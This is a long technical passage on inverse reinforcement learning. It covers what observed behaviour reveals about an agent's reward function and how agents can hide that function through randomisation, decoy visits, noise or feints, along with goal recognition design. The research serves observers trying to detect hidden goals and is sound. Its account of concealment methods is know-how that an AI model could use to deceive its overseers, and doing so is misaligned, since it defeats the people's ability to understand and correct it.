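Ng and Russell's 2000 method, as Cao and colleagues describe it, assumes that the agent always takes an optimal action and that rewards depend only on the state. A reward function fits if no other action would have been better than the one the agent took. A reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but choosing the widest margin is a convention, because the agent's behaviour doesn't show that its preference is as strong as possible.

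The optimality model also has no room for slips. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart developed, assumes instead that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The size of the bonus is the *temperature* λ, which is 1/β in the earlier notation. The agent's policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, with the bonus included. This looks like the Boltzmann model, but Q now allows for the agent's own randomness later on. If two equally good roads lead out of a crossroads, V there is higher by λ·ln 2, or about 0.69λ, than it would be with only one of them.

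To find the reward function, the observer compares two quantities for each candidate r. One is the total reward that the observed behaviour earns under r. The other is the most that any behaviour could earn in reward and bonus together. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, write the objective, with λ at 1, in a form equivalent to

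maximise over r: E_observed[r] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π)),

where H is the entropy of the policy. In practice a program can start with any r, work out how an agent with that reward would behave, and compare the result with the data. It raises the reward for actions that the real agent takes more often than predicted, lowers it for those taken less often, and repeats until the two match. A reward of zero no longer fits everything, because it predicts that the agent chooses at random.

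### What perfect data leave open

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and takes the first action 80% of the time. If the temperature is known to be 1, the rewards must differ by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. They could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If the temperature λ is unknown, the difference is 1.39λ, which could be any positive number, so the observer knows only that the first action has the higher reward. Watching for longer would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, but it wouldn't reveal the temperature or the amount added to both rewards.

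With more states, the gap is wider. Cao and colleagues proved that every reward function behind a given policy has the form

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′),

where T is the transition function and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The observer can choose the function v freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward function, and v is then the value that the agent places on each state.

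With n states and k actions, there are n·k rewards to find, but the policy gives only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free values, one for each state.

Suppose that λ is 1, γ is 0.9 and the convoy goes north at the fork 80% of the time. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is −0.22 for taking the north road and −1.61 for taking the south road, so the convoy prefers the north road for its own sake. If v is instead −1.54 just beyond the fork on the south road, both roads have a reward of −0.22, and the convoy is avoiding a penalty of 1.54 a step later. Discounted by 0.9, that penalty is 1.39, which produces the same 80%. The observer can't tell whether the convoy prefers the north road itself or is avoiding something on the south road.

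Setting v to a constant means assuming that the agent never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods make this assumption without stating it.

### A second environment

The ambiguity arises because the policy combines the reward for an action with the value of where it leads. An observer can separate them by watching the same agent, or another with the same reward function, where the same actions lead somewhere else. If roadworks divert both roads to the same place, a convoy rewarded for taking the north road will still take it 80% of the time, while one that was avoiding something on the south road will take each road half the time. Changing the discount rate also separates them here. With γ at 0.45, the first convoy still goes north 80% of the time, but the second does so only 67% of the time.

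Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Two environments with transition functions T and T̃ and discount rates γ and γ̃ are *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃·Σ T̃(s′ | s, a)·w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change that an observer could make to the reward function without affecting behaviour in one of the environments. If the two sides can match without either function being constant, the same change goes unnoticed in both, so at least two reward functions fit all the data. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failure in the same way. If they can't, the two policies together determine the reward function up to a constant.

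The equation has to hold for every state-action pair and has only two unknowns per state, so environments where actions have sufficiently varied effects will usually meet the condition. But two environments that barely differ may meet it and still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward.

A deadline can replace the second environment. An agent with a fixed reward function makes different choices as its time runs out, so each amount of remaining time gives the observer a new policy to compare. Cao and colleagues show that this is enough in many deterministic environments if the observer knows what the agent gains at the deadline. In their three-state example, a horizon of seven steps is enough.

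Observing the agent in a second environment can also reveal a wrong assumption, and this benefit may matter more to a suspicious observer. In a single environment, some reward function fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the data can never contradict the maximum causal entropy model. With two environments, n states and three actions per state, the observer must fit 4n independent action probabilities with only 3n rewards. If no reward function fits both policies, at least one assumption is wrong, although the observer can't tell which from this alone. Choosing environments that separate particular goals is a further problem.

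### Same best behaviour, same ranking

An observer may not need the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together reward functions that have the same consequences, and ask whether the data at least identify the right group. Two kinds of group are especially useful:

- reward functions with the *same optimal policies*, which agree on the best behaviour;
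- reward functions with the *same ordering of policies*, which also agree on which of any two policies is better.

Suppose that all three destinations are equally far away, and a convoy values the port at 10, the hospital at 9 and the airport at 0. A second convoy, with values of 10, 0 and 9, has the same optimal policy, which is to go to the port, but ranks the other two destinations in reverse. A third, with values of 10, 1 and 0, ranks the destinations in the same order as the first but still ranks policies differently, because policies can be random. Tossing a coin between the port and the airport is worth 5 on average to both the first and third convoys, which is less than the hospital is worth to the first but more than it is worth to the third.

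Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions order all policies alike exactly when three operations, in any combination, turn one into the other:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent gains an amount on entering a place and gives it back on leaving, so over a whole journey only the starting point matters.
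- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

How much the observer learns depends on how the agent chooses. If the agent is perfectly optimal, even its full policy only narrows the reward function down to those with the same optimal policies. If a convoy always goes to the port, for example, the observer can't tell how it compares the hospital with the airport. A Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy agent sometimes takes worse options, and takes very bad ones less often than slightly bad ones. The observer can therefore recover its whole preference ordering from its policy, even without knowing the temperature.

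An observer who knows the optimal policies can predict what an optimal agent will do in the same setting. If the port closes and nothing else changes, the observer needs the ordering of policies to find the best one that remains.

Neither is enough if the effects of actions change. Suppose that in fog a ferry lands at the port or the hospital with equal probability, and the observer has worked out that boarding it is worth 5. The port could be worth 10 and the hospital nothing, or the reverse. Once the fog clears and the ferry always lands at the port, a convoy with the first reward function would be keen to board, while one with the second would have no reason to. Skalse and colleagues proved that rewards that fitted the old data perfectly can take almost any values wherever the transition function changes. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in the ferry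 example, but the two convoys at the fork show that simpler reward functions can also fail to carry over to new conditions.

This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a hidden goal, because they usually worry about what the agent will do when circumstances change. To predict that, the observer needs to know the reward function up to a constant and perhaps a scale, and the agent's behaviour in one environment isn't enough to determine it.

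### When the observer has the wrong model

All these results assume that the observer's behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model an observer can afford, given unlimited data:

| The observer assumes | It still finds the right optimal policies if | It still finds the right ordering if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the model is exactly right | never, even with the right model |
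| Boltzmann rationality | the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | only the temperature is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | the error meets a condition with no simple description | only the temperature is wrong |

The Boltzmann model does best. It allows a driver's mistakes to follow any pattern, as long as the right road remains the most common choice at every junction. If the driver takes the wrong road at one junction six times out of ten, the observer will infer that it is the better road, whether the driver takes it out of habit or to deceive.

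None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or transition function. Suppose a haulier can collect 10 today or 15 tomorrow, has a discount rate of 0.9 per day, and waits because 15 tomorrow is worth 13.5 today. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.5 might infer that the haulier is choosing between a penalty of 10 today and one of 15 tomorrow, because the later penalty would count as only 7.5. This explanation fits the behaviour but gets the sign of the reward wrong. At the haulier's real discount rate, it predicts the opposite choice, since the later penalty would count as 13.5.

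Identifying rewards from two discount rates requires the observer to know both, which weakens the case for the method. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to find out afterwards which rate an agent used.

These standards are strict because they count a reward function as wrong if it disagrees about a single policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error instead, and concluded that a very mild mistake in the behavioural model can still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They had expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct ordering.

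### One policy, many pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer with a wrong model cannot learn the right one from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

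Any reward function can then explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and follows that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann list several pairs that fit perfectly and are plainly absurd as explanations. For a convoy that drives to the port, they would be:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Drives to the port whatever the reward |
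| 1 for each action the convoy takes, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action the convoy takes, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| The exact opposite of the real one | Does the opposite of what the real planner would do with that reward |

Observing the convoy in more environments doesn't rule out any of the four pairs. If the planner is unknown, each pair can be extended to cover whatever the convoy does next. Two environments were enough for Cao and colleagues only because they assumed the planner was known.

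The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits produces the policy when the planner runs on the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for any such pair.
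2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table.
3. So no pair that fits, including the real one, can be much simpler than those three.

The last pair in the table has only two more minus signs than the real pair, so an observer who prefers simpler pairs can't reliably distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the real pair is more complex than the absurd ones, at least for people, because it has to specify every human bias and how strong it is. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture.

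What counts as "slightly longer" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the real pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the real pair first. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex also fails, because other absurd pairs meet that requirement.

The result may be less bleak than it first sounds if the shortest program for the policy works by running the real planner on the real reward function. The absurd pairs of planner and reward function would then contain the real pair, with a few lines added to relabel it. An observer who could inspect the program might be better off, but one who could see only the policy would not.

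### A deceiver is one more planner

This scheme also covers deceivers. Suppose a convoy takes the north and coast roads to the port to mislead the observer. It may want to get there quickly but have a planner that starts each journey towards a false destination, or it may plan perfectly and value the observer's mistake. Both descriptions fit equally well, and no behaviour could show which is right.

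We can try to tell a deceiver from a convoy that is only avoiding the bridge by strengthening the bridge, as described earlier, but what this test shows also depends on what the observer assumes about how the convoy plans. If the convoy then goes south, an observer who assumes one particular way of planning will conclude that it had been avoiding the weak bridge. An observer who allows for any way of planning also has to consider that the convoy may be a deceiver that went south because it expected the test.

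The sceptical observer of the previous section avoided this problem by assuming a value for q, the share of agents that deceive. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, q is a prior probability for a planner. The likelihood of the behaviour given a reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Without P(p), the formula has no value, just as a move towards A told the sceptical observer nothing until it had a value for q.

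### What assumptions buy and what they cost

People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people usually don't work against their own interests, which would rule out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. They mention an early attempt in which a program starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

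Evidence about how the agent makes decisions can also help an observer infer its reward function. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely holding could beat her hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and call because his confidence makes her think he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

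If Alice were a program, an observer could read its code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and working out what the parts of a program or a brain represent requires further assumptions.

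Another option is to report the ambiguity by giving a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. Its method starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it by comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model. The distribution narrows with more pairs, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

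The distribution shows uncertainty that a single number would leave out, but its narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems. The method assumes that the trained model's response tends to be the one with the higher reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Bou and colleagues treat any widening as a possible sign of conflicting data or a misspecified reward, but the distribution can narrow even when the assumptions are false, because its width measures only the uncertainty that remains if they are true.

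Any assumption about the planner rules out some reward functions that fit the data, and if the assumption is wrong, the correct reward function may be among them. The observer often has no sign of the error, because the remaining reward functions can still fit the behaviour perfectly. As Chirra and colleagues note, IRL ordinarily assumes that the agent's behaviour is not deceptive. An observer who makes that assumption and watches the convoy go north on every trip to the port will infer that the convoy likes the north road.

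## Recovering a reward function from deceptive behaviour

Some agents have good reason to hide their reward functions. Rangers patrolling a forest, for example, spend more time where there are more animals, so a poacher who watches them could work out where to hunt. *AI Deception* describes the agent's problem as the dual of IRL, in which an observer looks for a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour. The agent looks for behaviour that will lead the observer to infer the wrong one.

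Chirra and colleagues studied this problem from the agent's side, but their results are just as useful to the observer. They compared an agent that acts as randomly as it can while still earning enough reward with agents that deliberately visit places they don't value.

### Randomness does not hide a preference

The first agent must earn a minimum return, E_min, on average. Subject to that, it makes its policy π as random as possible:

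maximise H(π) subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min,

where H is entropy and r is the agent's real reward function. Chirra and colleagues proved that an observer who knows this policy and applies maximum causal entropy IRL recovers the agent's whole ordering of policies. This holds however low E_min is, provided it is more than the agent would earn by acting completely at random. The proof has four steps:

1. Entropy is strictly concave in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and the return is linear. The agent's policy therefore also maximises H(π) + κ·(E_π[r] − E_min) for some number κ that is not negative.
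2. E_min is a constant, so the policy maximises E_π[κ·r] + H(π). An ordinary causal-entropy agent with the reward function κ·r would do exactly the same.
3. The observer's program finds a reward function r̃ for which this policy maximises E_π[r̃] + H(π).
4. If two reward functions produce the same policy in this model, they order all policies alike, even if the agents have different temperatures. So r̃ orders policies as r does.

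The last step uses Skalse and Abate's result about a wrong temperature. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the error in the temperature may depend on the reward function in any way. This matters because κ depends on r and E_min, and the observer knows neither.

Suppose a ranger chooses one of three areas each day, worth 3, 2 and 1. Choosing at random earns 2 a day on average. If the ranger has to average 2.5, the most random policy visits the areas 62%, 27% and 12% of the time. The logarithms of these shares fall in steps of 0.83, so an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 infers rewards equal to the real values multiplied by 0.83, plus a constant.

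If the ranger has to earn only 2.1, the shares are 38%, 33% and 28%, and the steps shrink to 0.15. A poacher would have to watch for longer to measure these smaller steps, but they still give the right order and spacing of the areas' values. The ranger has to visit the worse areas less often to earn the required return, so the poacher can infer what each area is worth from how often the ranger visits it.

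The observer needed little data in the experiments. Chirra and colleagues gave it ten runs of the randomised agent in each of three environments, and used IQ-Learn, a variant of causal-entropy IRL that works well with few demonstrations. They then measured how much the best policy for the recovered reward function would earn under the real one. That policy earned almost as much as the real optimum, even when the agent was required to earn only a little, so the observer could have done the task better than the agent it had watched.

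This measure shows only that the observer found the best behaviour, not that it recovered the full ordering. The theoretical guarantees for limited data are also much weaker than the experimental results. Chirra and colleagues' bound is useful only if demonstrations outnumber possible policies, and a 5 by 5 grid with four moves already has about 10^15 deterministic policies.

### Visits to places of little value

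The second step of the proof fails if the agent also deliberately visits places of little value, because its policy then doesn't maximise entropy plus a multiple of the real reward. The observer's model is now wrong about more than the temperature, so the observer can mistake a worthless place that the agent keeps visiting for a rewarding one.

Chirra and colleagues tested up to three versions of such a misleading agent in four environments:

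- *Random problems* have 28 to 40 states, each with a random reward.
- *Frozen Lake* is a slippery grid with holes, where every safe cell has a random value.
- *Four Rooms* is a grid in which the value of a cell depends mainly on the room.
- In *network defence*, the agent switches between configurations of a computer network, some of which are harder to attack than others.

The observer received the exact frequency with which each agent visited each state and took each action. Two measures compared the recovered rewards with the real ones. Pearson correlation is 1 if the two sets of rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance also ignores potential shaping. It runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones, and unrelated ones score about 0.71.

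| Environment | Randomised agent: correlation | Misleading agents: correlation | Randomised agent: EPIC distance | Misleading agents: EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.98 | 0.43 to 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
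| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Network defence | 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.67 |

In Four Rooms, the misleading agents hid their rewards almost completely. They hid them much less well in the random problems, where the most revealing version had a correlation of 0.77. In network defence, the observer learned more from the misleading agents than from the randomised agent, although Chirra and colleagues write that the misleading agents were consistently better at hiding their rewards.

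The low scores for the randomised agent in the larger grids and in network defence need not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about the ordering of policies, while these scores compare the rewards themselves. Two reward functions can order every policy the same way and still differ through redistribution, which affects EPIC distance. The scores could also be low because the IRL program stopped before it had fitted the data properly. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right.

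An agent can hide its reward function and still be predictable. The misleading agents followed deterministic policies, so an observer who was entirely wrong about their rewards could still have learned where they would go next. When Chirra and colleagues added randomness to these policies, the agents hid their rewards about as well as before.

### Noise in the learning process

A third way to hide a reward function is to add noise while the agent learns its policy. The usual standard is *differential privacy*. A training method meets it if, for any two nearly identical reward functions, the probability that the learned policy falls in any given set differs by at most a factor of e^b, apart from a small allowance. The number b is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

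In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods on 24 Frozen Lake maps with nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 to infinity (no noise). The observer knew the map and the policy, and used a version of Ng and Russell's widest-margin method to infer the reward function. The observer's error did not depend on the budget, and they conclude that the noise fails to protect the reward function.

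The conclusion is plausible, but constant error could also mean that the observer did equally badly with and without noise. Prakash and colleagues show recovered rewards that are partly right. On one map, the observer found a bar of obstacles. On another, it found a rewarding path along the edge but also mistook what may have been a dead end for a valuable place. The distances they used also count differences between rewards that no behaviour could reveal. If most of the error came from those differences, more noise would have changed it very little.

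The guarantee covers only reward functions that are nearly the same. A poacher only needs to know that an area is worth more than the others, not whether it is worth 3.0 or 3.1.

Chirra and colleagues tested another noisy method and found that it hid the reward function well. The correlations were 0.31 in the random problems, 0.11 in Frozen Lake and 0.09 in Four Rooms, close to those of the misleading agent that revealed least in that comparison. But the agent's return varied widely as the noise increased, and in Prakash and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with the same kind of noise did much worse at its task than the others. Noise may therefore hide the reward function partly by making the agent perform worse.

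### Observers that fit only part of the behaviour

In the experiments described so far, the observer did not allow for deception. Chirra and colleagues also tried two IRL variants for an observer who knows that the agent deliberately visits worthless places. Both variants divide the visited states into clusters, assuming that each cluster contains either places the agent values or misleading ones. They then look for a reward function that explains only part of the behaviour. One variant picks a cluster at random, and the other picks the cluster the agent visits most.

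Both variants did worse than ordinary IRL. Chirra and colleagues infer that ordinary IRL is the best strategy even for an observer who knows about the deception.

A simple example shows why discarding clusters can do harm. Suppose there are ten places, of which only A and B are valuable, each worth 10. The agent spends 30% of its time at A, 30% at B and 40% at C, which is worthless. The observer values each place in proportion to the time the agent spends there. Real IRL is less crude, but methods based on likelihood also tend to give too much reward to places the agent visits often (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*).

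| What the observer fits | Correlation with the real values |
|---|---|
| All three places | 0.65 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 0.39 on average |
| The most visited place | −0.17 |

An observer who fits a reward to all three places wrongly assigns value to C, the decoy, but also includes A and B. An observer who picks only the most visited place is left with C alone. The agent can stay longest at C and still meet its required return, because a short visit to a valuable place can earn more than a long stay at a worthless one.

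A suspicious observer might still do better than the two simple methods that failed. A sceptical observer would consider how an agent with a given reward function would deceive. Neither method does this, and neither estimates the probability that a particular cluster is the misleading one. Each method was also tested in only two of the four environments, the most-visited rule in the two grids and the random rule in the other two.

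Most of the study's results average only five random versions of an environment, and the largest grid is only 13 by 13. The same researchers designed the agents and chose the observers, and they assumed that the observer sees every state. Nearly every place in these environments has its own value, so the results may not apply to an agent that has one important goal and is indifferent to many states. These limits apply to the findings about misleading agents, but not to the theorem about randomised agents.

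### What the agent still has to earn

Chirra and colleagues defend ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by pointing out that the agent has to earn a minimum return, E_min, so some of the places it visits must be valuable. An observer who knows E_min can rule out any reward function under which the observed behaviour would earn less than that, without a model of how the agent makes its choices.

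Suppose a convoy makes 50% of its trips to the port, 40% to the airport and 10% to the hospital, and all trips cost the same. The observer doesn't know which destinations are valuable, but knows that the convoy has to earn at least 60% of the most it could. If each destination is worth either 1 or 0, there are seven possibilities:

| Valuable destinations | Share of the maximum earned | Still possible? |
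|---|---|---|
| Port | 50% | No |
| Airport | 40% | No |
| Hospital | 10% | No |
| Port and airport | 90% | Yes |
| Port and hospital | 60% | Yes |
| Airport and hospital | 50% | No |
| All three | 100% | Yes |

The port is valuable in every remaining case, so the observer can be sure that the convoy values it. If values between 0 and 1 are also possible and the best destination is worth 1, the port must be worth at least 0.2, because otherwise the convoy would earn less than 60% even if both other destinations were worth 1. The airport could still be worth nothing, although the convoy makes 40% of its trips there.

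Kim and colleagues give a general version of this condition. Write d for how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, with later visits discounted. A reward function r remains possible if

(max over d′ of r·d′) − r·d ≤ ε,

where the maximum is over everything the agent could have done, and ε is the largest loss the observer thinks it would accept. The condition doesn't depend on why the agent loses reward, so it applies to a deceiver as well as to a beginner.

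If several agents share a reward function, the observer can apply the condition to each agent and keep only the reward functions that satisfy it for all of them. Suppose a second convoy from the same firm has the same requirement and divides its trips equally between the port and the hospital. It would earn only 50% if the port and the airport were the valuable destinations, so the observer can rule out that reward function. The hospital must now also be worth at least 0.2.

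*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had shown that watching imperfect agents can greatly reduce the number of possible reward functions, but it assumed that the observer also sees an optimal agent. Kim and colleagues proved that an optimal agent isn't necessary if the imperfect ones cover enough different behaviour. They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each agent knew only one shortcut. As the number of agents rose from 1 to 20, the average loss of the truly optimal behaviour under the recovered reward function fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

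These agents were ignorant, not deceptive, and the method has three limits that matter more with a deceiver:

- The observer has to fix the scale of the rewards, because multiplying them by ten also multiplies the loss by ten.
- A reward function that gives everything the same value always passes, as it does when the observer assumes an optimal agent.
- The observer has to know ε. If it assumes too small a loss, it may exclude the real reward function.

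Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous ε and reducing it while checking how well the results perform. This is reasonable for training a robot, but an observer trying to infer a hidden reward function has nothing to check the results against, and so needs outside evidence of what the agent has to earn, such as a delivery contract or a fuel allowance.

An observer also loses information by choosing a single reward function from those that remain. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the observed agents do best compared with a poor baseline, such as an agent that acts at random. For the first convoy, with a baseline that visits all three destinations equally often, this rule would make the port and the airport both worth 1. If the airport is a decoy, the observer has accepted it as valuable, although the condition did not determine whether it was.

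How much the condition excludes depends on how much reward an agent must give up to mislead the observer. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025), agents kept at least 98% of their optimal reward while leading observers who used inverse reinforcement learning to false beliefs. Even a very strict minimum return would not have exposed these agents.

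### Whether any preference fits

An observer who doesn't know the required return can still use a *revealed-preference* test from economics to check whether any preference would explain the agent's choices. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes the standard result, Afriat's theorem, and a later version for more complicated budgets. The observer has to know which options were within the agent's budget each time and which one it chose. The test assumes that the agent always wants more and spends its whole budget.

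If an agent chooses one option when it could have had another for less, it must prefer the first. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, explains all the agent's choices if and only if these preferences never contradict each other, directly or through a chain of other choices.

Suppose a firm has ten driver-hours a week. In the first week, a trip to the port takes one hour and a trip to the hospital takes two. In the second week, roadworks reverse these times. The firm makes two port trips and four hospital trips in the first week, then four port trips and two hospital trips in the second. Each choice takes all ten hours in its own week but would have taken only eight in the other. The firm therefore seems to prefer each choice to the other, which no utility function can explain.

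To run the test, a program looks for a utility u_t and a positive weight w_t for each week t, so that for every pair of weeks s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + w_t·(cost of week s's choice at week t's prices − week t's budget).

For the firm, this requires u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2w_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2w_2, which can't both be true. If the firm had instead made eight port trips and one hospital trip in the first week, and the reverse in the second, neither choice would have been within the other week's budget. The firm's choices would then pass the test, but many different utility functions would fit them, and these would show only how the firm ranks its options, not the strength of its preferences.

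Unlike the rationality measure, this test needs no list of candidate goals. But a firm that regularly visits a decoy can pass the test because it looks like a firm that likes going there, and an honest firm can fail if its needs change between the two weeks. Pattanayak and colleagues show that deliberately suboptimal choices can also make the test's result less clear.

The test can find a contradiction only if the ratio of the two trip times changes between the weeks. If port trips had taken one hour and hospital trips two in both weeks, any two choices that used all ten hours would have passed.

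## Changing the conditions to separate candidate goals

Agents with different goals often act alike in one setting and differently in another, so the right change of setting can separate goals that no amount of watching in the first setting would. An observer who can close a road, move a camera or offer a bonus can make such a change directly, without waiting for roadworks to alter the ratio of two trip times, which may take a long time. Strengthening the bridge on the south road was a test of this kind.

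### Redesigning the environment in advance

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked how to arrange an environment so that any agent in it reveals its goal early. They measure how long a goal can stay ambiguous by *worst-case distinctiveness* (WCD), the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route to one goal while still on a shortest route to another. A lower WCD is better for the observer.

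"Goal Recognition Design" uses the example of an airport hall with two boarding gates. Suppose passengers enter at the middle of the bottom row of a grid, and the gates are four rows up, one two columns to the left and the other two columns to the right. Each gate is six steps away. A passenger going to either gate can walk straight up for four steps before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), the most steps a passenger can take on a shortest path before revealing their gate, is 4. A barrier across the middle column after the first step forces passengers to turn there, which reduces the WCD to 1. If the barrier is directly in front of the entrance, as in the published solution, the first step has to be left or right and the WCD is 0. Both gates are still six steps away.

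To calculate the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), a program takes each pair of goals and plans routes for two agents, one heading for each goal. It counts the steps they take together as slightly shorter than the steps they take apart. The difference is too small to make a longer route worthwhile, so both agents still take a shortest route, but they stay together for as long as they can. The WCD is the longest shared stretch for any pair.

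The program then looks for actions to forbid. It needs to consider only actions on the two routes that currently set the WCD, because forbidding any other action would leave those routes intact. It rejects any change that lengthens the shortest route to a goal. With 30 minutes per problem, it found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in a delivery domain and 9% in a block-stacking domain.

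These rates are modest partly because the program isn't allowed to make trips longer. It can only choose among equally short routes, and some maps have no alternatives of equal length. In the convoy example, the WCD is 20 minutes because the port and the hospital share a road as far as the crossroads. Each destination has only one quickest route, so no closure can reduce the WCD without delaying honest drivers.

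### What a feint does to the guarantee

Keren and colleagues proved that once an agent has taken more steps than the WCD, its path fits a shortest route to at most one goal. That goal must be the real one if the agent is honest and efficient, but a deceiver can make it a false one. In the hall with a barrier at the entrance, a passenger bound for the right-hand gate can step left first, which adds two steps to the route. An observer who trusts the WCD of 0 will immediately settle on the wrong gate. When the passenger turns back, the path no longer fits a shortest route to any goal, so the observer can tell that an assumption has failed.

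A later paper by Keren, Gal and Karpas, *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), allows each agent a limited number of extra steps, which it may waste through carelessness or use to hide its goal. With two extra steps, the WCD of the airport hall rises from 4 to 6. The single barrier then makes no difference, and it takes three barriers to reduce the WCD to 0.

The guarantee now holds even if the agent is deceptive, whatever its motive, because the observer rules out a goal only when no route within the allowance could still reach it. But the allowance has to cover any route the agent is willing to take, and the list of goals must still be complete.

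For the convoy, suppose that every trip has to end within 50 minutes, which is 20 more than the quickest trip takes. If two destinations are D minutes apart, the convoy is always at least D/2 minutes from one of them. After 50 − D/2 minutes, it can therefore no longer reach both in time:

| Destinations | Minutes apart | Latest time both are possible | With the coast road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
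| Airport and port | 30 | 35 min | 30 min |
| Airport and hospital | 40 | 30 min | 30 min |
| Port and hospital | 20 | 40 min | 40 min |

Closing the coast road lets the observer tell five minutes sooner whether the convoy is heading for the airport or the port. An analysis that assumed efficient agents would not show this benefit, since no quickest route uses that road. The WCD with the allowance does not reflect it either, and stays at 40 minutes because a convoy with 20 minutes to spare can wait at the crossroads between the port and the hospital.

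This is a general weakness of judging a design by its worst pair of goals. *Extended Goal Recognition Design with First-Order Computation Tree Logic* (Au, 2022) notes that WCD can fail to give useful guidance when some goals are too hard to tell apart. One alternative is *expected-case distinctiveness*, which weights each goal by how likely it is to be the real one (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017, *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*). If few convoys go to the hospital, this measure gives less weight to the hospital's overlap with the port. That may be the wrong choice against a deceiver, because a rare goal can be the one the observer most needs to detect.

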